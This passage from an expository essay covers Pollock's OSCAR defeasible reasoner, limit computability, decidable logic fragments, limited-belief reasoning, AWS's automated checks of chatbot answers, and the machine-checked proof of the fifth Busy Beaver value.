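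The four rules do not always determine a single labelling. Suppose Jones tells an agent in a windowless room that it is raining, and Smith, who is equally reliable, says that it isn't. Each report supports a defeater for the inference from the other. The rules permit two labellings, one in which the inference from Jones's report is undefeated and one in which the inference from Smith's is. OSCAR accepts an argument only if it is undefeated in every permitted labelling, so the agent forms no belief about whether it is raining.

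A lottery with a million tickets and one winner works the same way. For each ticket, the agent has a strong reason to believe that it will lose. But if all the others lose, that ticket wins, so the arguments about the others together form a defeater for the argument about that ticket. There are a million permitted labellings, each with a different winner. The agent therefore does not accept that any particular ticket will lose, although it can still accept that each one is very unlikely to win.

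### Justified and warranted conclusions

Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* if it is undefeated relative to the arguments the agent has built so far, and *warranted* if it is undefeated relative to all the arguments the agent could ever build from the same inputs. If the three arguments about the crate are the only relevant ones, "the crate is red" is warranted throughout, although it is not justified while the agent has considered the schedule but not the notice.

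Whether a conclusion is justified depends on how far the agent has got in its reasoning, while whether it is warranted depends only on the inputs and the rules of reasoning. A conclusion can be justified and warranted but still false. If the notice was a mistake and the red lamps were on, the crate may be white, even though the agent reasoned perfectly from the information it had.

Most research on defeasible reasoning is about agents that withdraw beliefs because they receive new information. Pollock points out that an agent may also have to withdraw a belief because it has constructed a new argument from information it already had. He calls reasoning *doubly defeasible* when beliefs can be withdrawn for either reason. The conclusion about the crate changed status twice with no new information in the store, and the same would happen to "Harlan built pump 12" once the maintenance system combined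 its four old entries.

Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, describe the consequence as a system whose results depend on how much it computes as well as on its input. Two agents with the same premises and rules can therefore disagree because one has reasoned for longer.

### Answers that are right in the limit

A deductive reasoner's list of conclusions only grows. At every stage the list is incomplete, but every conclusion on it is warranted. A defeasible reasoner's list may both lack warranted conclusions and contain unwarranted ones.

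An AI system's verdicts on its own beliefs may still be right in the limit, meaning that they settle on the right answer after finitely many changes. Questions that a procedure can answer in this way are called limit-computable. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied this weaker kind of computation in papers published in 1965. For the halting problem, a procedure can run the machine for n steps and guess "yes" if it has stopped by then and "no" otherwise, so the guess changes at most once as n increases.

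Pollock claims that warranted conclusions are limit-computable in this sense, where the guesses at stage n are the conclusions justified after n steps. He compares the process to a soap bubble that wobbles less and less. At any moment the bubble covers some points outside its final shape and misses some inside it, but every point ends up permanently inside or outside the bubble.

The agent pays for this method by not knowing when it has finished. Suppose there were a program s that computed, for each question x, a stage s(x) after which g never changes its answer. We could then decide every question of this type in two steps:

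1. Compute s(x).
2. Output g(x, s(x)).

So if the type of question is undecidable, no such s exists. It is also impossible for a program to give no advance estimate but always display a signal at some point after its answer has become final, because we could then decide the question by waiting for the signal and reading the answer.

In the halting example, "yes" is always final, but a "no" that will last forever looks the same as a "no" that will change at the next step. When OSCAR presumes that a machine never stops, it likewise cannot tell whether it will later have to withdraw that conclusion.

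In some cases, a signal does show that a conclusion is final. Pollock (1998) describes a stand-alone version of OSCAR that stops when its queue of pending inferences is empty, in his patent on the program, *Architecture for an artificial agent that reasons defeasibly*. Its answers are then final for those inputs, because it has no inferences left to draw. But wherever warrant is undecidable, any signal that never appears too early must fail to appear for infinitely many conclusions. If it were missing for only finitely many, a table could supply the answers for those, and warrant would be decidable.

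### Do the verdicts have to settle?

Pollock proposed a standard for programs of this kind in *How to reason defeasibly* (1992). As he restates it in *The Theoretical Basis*, the standard has two clauses, which apply to every proposition p that the reasoner is trying to settle:

- If p is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage where p is justified and stays justified.
- If p is not warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage where p is unjustified and stays unjustified.

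The standard lets a reasoner reverse its judgment about a conclusion any finite number of times. A reasoner that meets it eventually settles on the right answer about whether each conclusion is warranted, so OSCAR can meet it only if warranted conclusions are limit-computable.

An agent's provisional conclusions eventually stop changing if it has only finitely many defeasible inferences available, for much the same reason as in default theories with finitely many variable-free defaults. Only finitely many proofs can then affect which inferences are defeated, and each proof stays in the inference graph once the agent has found it. Once the agent has found the last one, no inference changes status again, although the agent cannot tell which proof is the last.

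With infinitely many defeasible inferences, a conclusion can change status forever. Suppose an agent reviews software using two general rules:

- If program x has passed its tests, that is a prima facie reason to believe that x is ready for release. "x runs forever on input n" undercuts this inference, whatever n is.
- For every x and n, the agent has a prima facie reason to believe that x runs forever on n. A proof that x stops on n rebuts this.

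An agent might assess a program that has passed its tests and stops on every input. The agent first accepts that the program is ready. It then considers input 1, presumes that the program runs forever on that input, and withdraws its approval. After simulating the program until it stops, the agent restores its approval and moves on to input 2. The conclusion that the program is ready is warranted because every defeater is itself defeated, but the agent may keep changing its verdict as long as there are inputs to consider.

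Considering the arguments in a better order would solve the problem for this program but not in general. The conclusion "x is ready for release" is warranted exactly when x has passed its tests and stops on every input. No procedure always settles on the right answer about whether a program stops on every input, whatever order it reasons in, as the argument about the program r showed for default logic. So for some sets of prima facie reasons, the warranted conclusions are not limit-computable, and no reasoner meets Pollock's standard for every set.

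Pollock's result allows for this. He proved that his type of reasoner meets the standard under certain assumptions about the structure of its prima facie reasons and the quality of its deductive component. He calls these assumptions reasonable, and they must exclude rules like the software reviewer's. A general agent's rules may not satisfy them. Pollock wants such an agent to learn generalisations and apply them to new objects without limit, so the number of inferences it has to consider may be infinite. A designer would have to check the agent's rules, including any it learns later.

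A reasoner that meets the standard may still be useless in practice. If its verdicts for the first billion stages were replaced with random ones, it would still meet both clauses, which concern only the verdicts it eventually settles on. The standard does not measure how good the verdicts are after a minute, which depends on the arguments the program builds first.

It is also somewhat unclear what the verdicts should settle on. Whether a conclusion is warranted depends on the rules for labelling a graph, and Prakken and Horty recount that Pollock changed these rules more than once. One difficulty was arguments that defeat themselves. Suppose a witness, John, says he is not credible. If the agent believes him, it has a reason not to, and if it does not believe him, that reason disappears. Pollock's rules from the mid-1990s leave the statement unlabelled, and the agent accepts neither it nor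 anything else that rests only on John's word.

The same rules gave odd results for larger circles of witnesses. Suppose Albert and Bob each say that the other is unreliable, while Albert and Donald disagree about whether a suspect hit the victim. The agent then believes neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect. But if instead Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable, and Carole calls Albert unreliable, the agent believes Donald. In 2009 Pollock concluded that this difference was a mistake and revised the rules again. An agent running the older version could settle permanently on an answer that its designer later considered wrong.

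### Acting on a conclusion that may not last

Pollock advises that an agent act on whatever conclusions are justified when the time to act arrives. *The Theoretical Basis* describes defeasible conclusions as "innocent until proven guilty", so an agent can reasonably act on one without proving that it will never have to retract it. *OSCAR*, another version of the paper, adds that an agent may set a problem aside once it has a provisional solution but must never forget the problem, because a later argument may reopen it. The program for such an agent runs in an endless loop and never finally solves any problem.

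The 2007 paper applies this to plans. A planner looks for threats, which are ways a plan could fail, and in a rich language this search may never end. The agent therefore has to assume provisionally that there are no threats, and repair or withdraw the plan if it finds one. It also cannot wait for the best possible plan, since a better one may always turn up, so Pollock recommends adopting a good plan and replacing it when a better one appears.

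Accepting conclusions provisionally is sensible when the agent can correct its mistakes. If it sorts a crate into the wrong bay because it has the colour wrong, it can move the crate once it corrects that belief, but it can't undo destroying the crate. Knowing that its beliefs will eventually converge on the right answer puts no bound on the chance that its current verdict is wrong, so the agent can't use convergence alone to decide when an irreversible action is safe.

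OSCAR takes the stakes into account in one way, by giving each question a degree of interest and accepting an answer only if its support is at least that strong. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference. But strength measures how good the reasons are, not how thoroughly the agent has searched for defeaters. "The crate is red" has the same strength a second after the agent infers it as it does after a week of searching without finding a defeater.

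A designer could separately require the agent to spend a minimum amount of time looking for defeaters before an irreversible action, with more time when a mistake would do more harm. The agent could also record how often its conclusions are later defeated. If 2 out of 1,000 conclusions that survived a minute of searching were defeated during the next hour, that is useful evidence about similar conclusions. It gives only a prima facie reason to trust them, since an unusual question may need much longer arguments than those in the record.

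### Was OSCAR the only system of its kind?

Pollock wrote that, as far as he knew, OSCAR was the only working program that handled double defeasibility. He inferred that it was also the only working defeasible reasoner that could use a logic as strong as first-order logic.

Pollock's patent weakens the first claim. In it, he concedes that OSCAR's overall structure resembles that of truth maintenance systems, programs from the late 1970s onwards that update stored beliefs when the support for them changes. Such a system can withdraw a belief that depends on the absence of another conclusion when the attached reasoner derives that conclusion, even if no new information has arrived. Pollock objects that these systems usually recognised only rebutting defeaters and contained only rudimentary reasoners. OSCAR was therefore distinctive in combining both types of defeater with a deductive component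 that could in principle find every first-order proof.

The inference to the second claim holds only for programs meant to meet Pollock's standard. A program could search for first-order proofs of a defeater for ten seconds, conclude from a timeout that there is none, and never check again. It would use first-order logic without double defeasibility, but some of its mistakes would be permanent. Prakken and Horty credit Pollock with some of the earliest work on argumentation with limited resources. They also list several other systems that combine deductive and defeasible rules, but they do not assess whether OSCAR was unique.

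According to *The OSCAR Project* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, OSCAR lay dormant after Pollock's death until Kevin O'Neill revived it. The program proves one of the hardest exercises in a standard logic textbook in less than a tenth of a second. But as of that entry, there was no sign that it had been extended beyond elementary logic to operators such as "necessarily" or "believes that", which an agent would need to reason directly about what others believe.

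## Restricting the language so that every check ends

An agent that reasons in full first-order logic, as OSCAR does, may never learn that its search for defeaters is over. It can avoid this by using a restricted language, which limits the beliefs it can express. In many such languages, a procedure can always decide whether premises entail a belief. The agent can then also confirm that its premises do not contradict a belief, which no procedure can do for every set of first-order premises.

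### Six decidable languages

Propositional logic has no quantifiers, so it can describe pumps only one at a time. Other decidable languages keep some use of "for all" and "there exists":

- The *two-variable fragment* contains the first-order sentences that use only the variables x and y. A sentence may reuse them. For example, ∀x (Pump(x) → ∃y (Inspects(y, x) ∧ ∃x Supervises(x, y))) means that every pump has an inspector who has a supervisor.
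- The *guarded fragment* allows any number of variables, but every quantifier needs a guard, which is a basic statement linking all the variables in the part that follows. In "for all x, y and z, if x inspects y for z, then …", the guard is "x inspects y for z".
- In the *∃∀ class*, every sentence begins with all its "there exists" quantifiers, followed by all its "for all" quantifiers. A program can decide whether such sentences are consistent.
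- *Description logics* have no variables. They describe classes of objects and relations between pairs of objects. A basic one is called ALC.
- *Presburger arithmetic* has quantifiers over the whole numbers and addition, but no multiplication. Here the question is whether a sentence is true of the whole numbers, not whether it is true in every interpretation. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that this is decidable.

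The two-variable fragment, the guarded fragment and the ∃∀ class also exclude function symbols, such as the ′ in the axioms for the two-state machine.

The table gives the running time for the hardest sentences of length n. "Exponential" means roughly 2ⁿ steps, and "doubly exponential" means roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

| Language | Can express | Cannot express | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
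| Propositional logic | If pump 12 is in hall 3, Harlan built it | Harlan built every pump in hall 3, however many there are | Exponential with all known methods |
| Two-variable fragment | Every pump is older than every valve | If x is upstream of y and y is upstream of z, then x is upstream of z | At least exponential; doubly exponential with known methods |
| Guarded fragment | Whenever a technician inspects a pump for a client, the technician sends the client a report | Every pump is older than every valve | Doubly exponential |
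| ∃∀ class | If x is upstream of y and y is upstream of z, then x is upstream of z | Every pump has an inspector | At least exponential; doubly exponential with known methods |
| ALC | Every pump has a certified inspector | Anyone who installed and inspected the same pump is suspended | Exponential |
| Presburger arithmetic | Every number is either twice some number or one more than that | z is the product of x and y | At least doubly exponential; triply exponential with known methods |

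Typical problems are often much easier than the worst case. Programs for propositional logic routinely solve industrial problems with millions of basic statements.

One decidable language can easily express some sentences that another cannot, but a designer cannot safely merge the two, because the combination may be undecidable. For example, Presburger arithmetic becomes undecidable if we add one predicate, such as "machine number x is faulty", without specifying which numbers it is true of.

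### Why the check must end

The ∃∀ class has the shortest proof of decidability. Suppose a sentence has m "there exists" quantifiers and k names, and is true in some interpretation. We can choose m objects that make the "there exists" part true. If we keep only those and the named objects, the "for all" part remains true, because it held for every object. So the sentence is also true in an interpretation with at most m + k objects (or one object, if m and k are both 0).

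A program can therefore count the quantifiers and names to get a size limit, try every interpretation up to that limit, and report an inconsistency if none makes all the beliefs true. In full first-order logic, no program can compute such a limit.

The four conflicting entries about pump 12 belong to this class:

1. ∀x (Hall3(x) → Harlan(x))
2. ∀x (Harlan(x) → ¬Recent(x))
3. Hall3(12)
4. Recent(12)

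The sentences contain one name and no "there exists", so the program needs to consider only one object. With three predicates, there are eight interpretations. Sentences 3 and 4 rule out all but two of these. Sentence 2 is false in the one where Harlan(12) is true, and sentence 1 is false in the other. The program has now shown that the entries conflict. If they had been consistent, it would have found an interpretation that made them all true.

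The proof fails for "every pump has an inspector", because discarding objects may remove a pump's inspector. An agent using this language cannot use that sentence as a premise but can derive it, for example from "one technician inspects everything". To test the entailment, the program adds the negation, "there is a pump that nobody inspects", to the premises. The negation has its quantifiers in the permitted order.

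### What one belief loses

Suppose a factory's scheduling agent believes that anyone on leave has a colleague at work who covers for them and is certified on every machine they operate. In first-order logic:

∀x (OnLeave(x) → ∃y (Covers(y, x) ∧ ¬OnLeave(y) ∧ ∀z (Operates(x, z) → Certified(y, z))))

This sentence fits none of the six languages. It relates three things at once, and no single basic statement links them. We can move it into the two-variable fragment by replacing the part about machines with a new predicate, "y is qualified to replace x":

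∀x (OnLeave(x) → ∃y (Covers(y, x) ∧ ¬OnLeave(y) ∧ Qualified(y, x)))

Suppose that Ana, who operates press 4, is on leave and only Ben covers for her. The original sentence entails that Ben is certified on press 4, but the new one entails only that he is qualified to replace Ana, and nothing connects this to press 4. If a record shows that Ben's certificate for press 4 has lapsed, it contradicts the original beliefs but not the rewritten ones. The rewrite lets the agent finish every check, but it removes an invalidation condition.

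A designer can recover part of the meaning with a separate rule for each known machine, such as "anyone qualified to replace an operator of press 4 is certified on press 4". These rules fit the two-variable fragment, but a new machine has no rule until someone adds one.

A propositional version loses more of the rule's meaning. If we write the rule as "onLeave → hasQualifiedCover" and test it for one employee at a time, the agent can't tell that Ana and Ben, who cover only for each other, must not both be on leave. "onLeave" and "hasQualifiedCover" can both be true when the agent tests Ana, and again when it tests Ben. Separate statements for every pair of employees would fix this, but only for a fixed list of staff.

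### Restricting the inferences instead

Logics of limited belief keep a more expressive language and restrict how far the agent reasons. Hector Levesque, who distinguished explicit from implicit beliefs, developed the current approach with Yongmei Liu and Gerhard Lakemeyer in 2004. Each belief has a level, the number of case splits the agent may use to reach it.

At level 0, the agent has its stored sentences and one rule, which lets it conclude B if it holds "A or B" and knows that A is false. In a case split, the agent chooses one unknown value, considers every possibility for it, and accepts whatever follows in all of them.

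Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, gives the example of an agent that knows that Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and that whoever he is, he is rich. This entails "Frank is rich or Fred is rich". The agent does not believe it at level 0, because the simple rule applies only once the agent has ruled out Frank or Fred as the father. At level 1, the agent can split on who the father is:

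- If he is Frank, then Frank is rich.
- If he is Fred, then Fred is rich.
- If he is anyone else, this contradicts what the agent knows, so the case drops out.

The conclusion follows in every remaining case, so the agent believes it at level 1. "Anyone else" covers infinitely many possible people, but the program only has to try a few stand-ins, because people the sentences do not name are interchangeable. The check therefore ends at every level, even for sentences with quantifiers.

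An agent that does not believe p at level 1 cannot conclude that p does not follow from its beliefs. Schwering therefore includes a separate test for whether p is possible, in which the agent fixes a limited number of unknown values and tries to describe a consistent situation where p is true. If the agent succeeds, its stored beliefs are consistent with p. The agent can use this test before applying a default, although it will sometimes fail to confirm an assumption that is consistent.

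*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) analyses how many steps a check takes when the sentences have no quantifiers. If the stored beliefs and the query have a total length of n, a check at level k takes at most about 2ᵏ × nᵏ⁺³ steps, so each extra level multiplies the limit by 2n. A check at a high enough level finds every consequence of such sentences, but in Schwering's first-order version no level is guaranteed to find them all.

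Chen and colleagues also found that if the level can vary with the question, deciding what the agent believes is probably harder than ordinary propositional entailment. The reasoner has to choose how to use a limited number of splits, and their order matters. In one of their examples, the value of f determines whether g₁ or g₂ is relevant, so two splits are enough if the reasoner starts with f but not if it starts with g₁.

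The approach is useful only if a few splits are usually enough. Schwering tested this with a program called LIMBO. On hard Sudoku puzzles from the *New York Times*, it filled in an average of 44.2 cells at level 0, 11.2 at level 1 and 1.8 at level 2, in about four seconds per puzzle. A set of extremely difficult puzzles took nearly 50 minutes per puzzle and sometimes required level 5. On small Minesweeper boards, LIMBO won 62.0% of games at level 0, 87.3% with one split allowed and 87.8% with two, and a third split brought no improvement. These results support the approach for puzzles with a few fixed rules, which use little of what the language can express. They are weaker evidence that it would work for a large store of varied beliefs.

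### Ontology reasoners

Description logics are widely used to write ontologies, which are collections of definitions and general statements about the terms in a field. An ontology reasoner works out which classes belong to which others and whether any definition contradicts itself. For example, if one editor defines viral pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a virus, and another states that every disease caused by a virus is infectious, the reasoner lists viral pneumonia among the infectious diseases.

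OWL 2, the web standard for ontologies since 2009, uses a description logic that is more expressive than ALC and has an even longer worst-case running time. Large ontologies often use a much smaller language. SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts, uses one without "not" or "or", in which the running time grows only polynomially. The reasoner ELK can classify the whole vocabulary in seconds.

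### Checking a language model's answers

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. Language models first translate the company's policy document into logical rules, which people can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims. An SMT solver, a program that combines propositional reasoning with theories such as arithmetic, then compares the premises and claims with the logical rules.

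AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* includes this rule about parental leave:

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

It means that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible. If an employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible, the solver confirms that the claim follows.

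Variables in these rules can be true or false, whole numbers, decimals, or items from a fixed list. The documented operators include no quantifiers, so the rules have the same limitation as the propositional version of the rule about Ana and Ben. Checking is decidable if the rules only add numbers, compare them and multiply them by constants, but it is undecidable in general if they can multiply whole-number variables by each other. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that rules with non-linear arithmetic may time out.

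The service can return seven verdicts, which An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define as follows:

- **Valid:** the rules and premises entail the claim. (The claim need not be valid in the logical sense.)
- **Invalid:** the rules and premises entail that the claim is false.
- **Satisfiable:** they entail neither.
- **Impossible:** the premises contradict the rules.
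- **Translation ambiguous:** the language models disagree too much about the translation.
- **No translations:** the models cannot express the text with the policy's variables.
- **Too complex:** the text or its translation is too long to process.

Even correct logic can give the wrong verdict if the translation loses part of the meaning. In AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the example of an Invalid answer is a chatbot telling someone with three months' service that she qualifies for parental leave, when the policy gives leave to employees with at least a year. But that rule does not entail that nobody else gets leave. By An and colleagues' definitions, the verdict would be Satisfiable unless the translation also included that only those employees get leave.

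In another example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Her normal price is $35.75 with tax, but if she first buys $15 of park credit for $9, the total falls to about $35.34. Two Claude models wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. The service returned Satisfiable and described one purchase that would get her in and one that would not. This is more useful, but still not quite right. She asked whether *there exists* an affordable way to enter, and one does, so the chatbot's answer is false. The translation left the amount of credit as an open variable, without "there exists".

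Exceptions cause problems too. An airline's policy gave no refund to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but listed exceptions elsewhere, such as passengers denied boarding. The models translated both the general rule and the exceptions as strict rules, so a question about a passenger denied boarding returned Impossible. A default would have let the exception override the general rule, but this language has no defaults, so someone has to write the exception into the rule itself.

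AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but did not explain how it had measured this. An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, report a more detailed test on 563 answers about policy documents, each checked three times. The test used the translated rules without corrections.

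| Correct verdict | Decisions | Service returned "Valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,131 | 169 (14.9%) |
| Anything else | 558 | 10 (1.8%) |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the service approved, about 1 in 18 was wrong. A panel of three language-model judges approved more than twice as many correct answers, and about 1 in 13 of its approvals was wrong. An and colleagues argue that the service's low approval rate is acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than passing a question to a person.

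Correcting the rules by hand helps. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. However, only about a third of these tests were new to those people.

Independent measurements are hard to find. *The cure?* (2025), a blog post about the service by the consultancy tecRacer, repeats Amazon's 99% figure but warns that the matter is complicated. An and colleagues' test set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat their measurement exactly.

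### Are these languages too weak?

Pollock objects that decidable logics are too weak for a generally intelligent agent, which is a good argument against giving an agent only one of these languages. An agent limited to Presburger arithmetic, for example, could not define prime numbers, so it could not state Goldbach's conjecture in the usual way.

An agent can keep most of its beliefs in full first-order logic and express some, such as those about a staff rota or a refund policy, in a decidable language. A program can tell whether a sentence belongs to such a language just by looking at how it is written.

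How much the agent gains depends on the question. Anything that follows from part of its beliefs follows from all of them, so a contradiction in one part is a contradiction in the whole. But a part can be consistent when the whole is not. Suppose one module contains the two entries about hall 3, and another contains the two entries about when Harlan built pumps and when pump 12 was built. A complete check of each module finds no conflict, even though the four entries together are inconsistent.

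The agent can rule out conflicts between two modules if each is consistent, they share no names or predicates, and neither limits how many objects there are. Where a module shares terms with the agent's other beliefs, Pollock's objection still applies, because the agent can confirm that a belief is consistent with the module but cannot, in general, confirm that it is consistent with everything else the agent knows.

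## Limiting the search and keeping checkable proofs

When an agent keeps some of its beliefs in full first-order logic, the language does not guarantee that every check will end. The agent can still end any check by limiting how long it searches, but some checks will then end without an answer.

### Yes, no or unknown

To find out whether p follows from its premises, the agent can alternate between two searches:

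1. Search for one second for a proof of p from the premises. If the search finds one, return "yes".
2. Search for one second for a finite interpretation in which the premises are true and p is false. If the search finds one, return "no".
3. Resume both searches where they stopped. When the total time reaches the budget, return "unknown".

The agent has to alternate between the two searches because either may run forever. Its "yes" and "no" answers are always right. It may answer "unknown" because it stopped just before finding a proof or a counterexample, or because neither search could ever succeed, since only infinite interpretations make the premises true and p false.

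A timeout alone is therefore not evidence that a machine will eventually stop or that it will run forever. Suppose we run two machines for a million steps and both time out. One is the altered two-state machine, which marks one cell after another forever. The other is a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps.

A timeout becomes evidence if the agent knows how often similar searches time out. If searches time out for 5% of the sentences that follow from its premises and 60% of those that don't, then a timeout multiplies by 12 the odds that a sentence doesn't follow. Those rates hold only for questions like the ones in the agent's records.

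SMT solvers, such as the one in Amazon's checking service, report timeouts in this way. Their standard language allows three replies to the question of whether some sentences are consistent: "sat" for yes, "unsat" for no, and "unknown". Tools that try to prove that programs terminate also have a third reply, and an annual competition gives them a reason to use it. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, describe the rules of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. Each tool receives a program in the language C and has 15 minutes of processor time to determine whether it stops on every input. The scores are:

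| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly answers that the program always stops | +2 |
| Correctly answers that it can run forever, with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correctly answers that it can run forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly answers that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly answers that it always stops | −32 |

A tool that answers "always stops" and is right with probability p gains 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "can run forever" is the same if the tool's proof is certain to be valid. A tool with a 90% chance of being right should therefore answer "unknown".

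### Erring on one side

Some checkers always finish and never miss a fault, but they raise false alarms. They replace the exact question with an approximation that is easier to settle.

A checker can prove that the altered two-state machine never stops without calculating every situation the machine will reach. It can use a larger set that is easier to describe. Let C contain every situation in which the machine is at a blank cell and all the cells to its right are blank. The machine starts in C. From any situation in C, it marks its cell and moves right to another blank cell, so it stays in C. It stops only at a marked cell, and in C it is always at a blank one, so it never stops. C also includes situations that never occur, such as ones with blank cells to the machine's left, but these don't affect the proof.

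A cruder approximation, which tracks only the machine's state and the symbol in its current cell, raises a false alarm. It has no information about the next cell, so it must allow for the possibility that the cell is marked, which would stop the machine. But an approximation of this type, however crude, never misses a machine that really does stop, because every set that covers the machine's run and is closed under its instructions includes the situation in which it stops.

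The same method works for beliefs. The scheduling agent's rule about cover for people on leave became weaker when we rewrote it for the two-variable fragment, so a check could miss a conflict. The agent could instead use a stronger rule, which requires the covering colleague to be certified on every machine in the factory, not only those the absent person operates. This rule also fits the fragment, so if the rest of the staff records do too, a program can decide whether they are consistent with the rule.

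If the records are consistent with the stronger rule, they are also consistent with the original one, because the stronger rule implies the original. The check therefore misses no conflict. But it raises a false alarm if Ben, who covers for Ana, isn't certified on a press that Ana never uses. The agent can then test the original rule with a limited search or ask a person.

### Almost all programs

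Undecidability doesn't determine how often a limited search fails. In 2006, Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that for one common type of Turing machine, such a search almost never fails. They described a set B of programs and a fast procedure that determines whether a program is in B and, if so, whether it halts. The proportion of n-state programs in B approaches 100% as n increases.

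Each machine starts at the left end of a blank tape. If it tries to move left from the first cell, its head falls off the tape and the run ends, but this does not count as halting. B is the set of programs that halt or fall off before repeating a state. We can test whether a program with n states is in B by running it for n steps, because by then it must have halted, fallen off or repeated a state.

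A program with many states usually enters a new state at each of its early steps. The run so far doesn't restrict the instruction for that state, so among all programs that have behaved identically until then, half move the head left next and half move it right. The head therefore moves at random, and a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape eventually falls off with probability 1.

The proportion approaches 100% slowly. Half of such walks fall off at the first step and five-eighths within three steps, but it takes about 6,400 steps for 99% to fall off. The machine must get through those steps without repeating a state, so by a rough calculation, B includes 99% of programs only when they have tens of millions of states.

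The theorem also depends on the tape having an end. Another common type of Turing machine has a tape that is infinite in both directions, so the head cannot fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether their result holds for these machines. They showed only that some easy programs make up a fixed share of the total on any such model. For example, about 13.5% of programs with many states have no instruction to halt.

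They compare the situation to a programming language in which a text with syntax errors counts as a program that does nothing. Almost every text would then be a trivial program, but we couldn't conclude anything from this about the programs people write. An agent's questions don't come from a random selection of programs either, so a designer can't use the theorem to predict how often a search will time out.

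### The five-state Busy Beaver

A complete survey of small machines gives a better idea of where the hard cases are. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps, S(n), that a machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether such a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because any machine still running after that never halts.

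The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer. They belong to bbchallenge, an online collaboration that began in 2022. Most of its contributors have no academic position, and some are anonymous.

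The 1989 machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, which shows only that S(5) is at least that large. To prove that S(5) is exactly that number, the collaboration had to show that every five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instructions of a five-state machine, but many of these machines behave identically. To avoid repeating work, the proof starts with a machine that has no instructions and runs it until it reaches a missing one. It then creates a separate machine for each possible instruction and runs each until it reaches another missing instruction. Two machines that differ only in instructions they never use therefore count as one, as do machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

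The proof applies a series of *deciders* to each machine. Blanchard and colleagues use this word for a program that always finishes and outputs "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". The methods below are in approximate order, because the proof runs some more than once with different limits.

| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Approximating the tape by the short strings that can occur on it | 6,005,142 | 0 |
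| Approximating the tape by lists of repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Approximating the tape with a finite automaton | 23 | 0 |
| Approximating the tape with a weighted finite automaton | 17 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine with an existing proof | 24 | 0 |
| **Total** | **133,005,895** | **48,379,894** |

A loop detector settled 96.7% of the machines. A machine is in a loop if it returns to exactly the same situation, or to the same situation further along the tape, as the altered two-state machine does. The detector runs each machine for a limited number of steps, so it also finds those that halt early.

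The next four methods are one-sided approximations. Each looks for a set like C that contains the machine's starting situation, is closed under its instructions and includes no situation in which the machine halts. The methods differ in which sets they can describe. A finite automaton can describe any set that has a regular pattern, and a weighted automaton can also describe some sets that don't.

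Loop detection left about six million machines unsettled, and only 183 of them halt. For these machines, a timeout was excellent evidence of running forever, correct about 32,850 times for each mistake. But the 1989 record holder is one of the 183, so anyone who had accepted the timeouts as proofs would have got the value of S(5) wrong.

The last 13 machines each needed their own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no computer could find the loop by running the machine one step at a time. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

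### Checking the proof by machine

An argument about 181 million machines is too long for a person to check. When Allen Brady proved in 1983 that S(4) is 107, he studied printouts of the last machines' runs until he was satisfied that none would stop, so readers had to trust his judgement.

The collaboration wrote its proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a *proof assistant*, or program that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Coq generates all the machines, runs the deciders and checks the individual proofs. The collaboration also used it to prove that the deciders are correct and that the list leaves out no machine that matters. The whole proof takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores.

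A reader still has to trust three things:

- Coq itself and the computer it runs on.
- One widely accepted axiom, which states that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.
- A file of 121 lines that defines Turing machines and states the theorem.

No one needs to read the rest of the proof, which is about 38,000 lines including imported material. Coq experts also reviewed the proof to make sure it didn't exploit a bug in the program.

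### Six states and more

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. When Blanchard and colleagues published their paper, the collaboration had written about 2,000 individual proofs, and about 1,214 machines, or roughly one in 27 million, were still unsettled.

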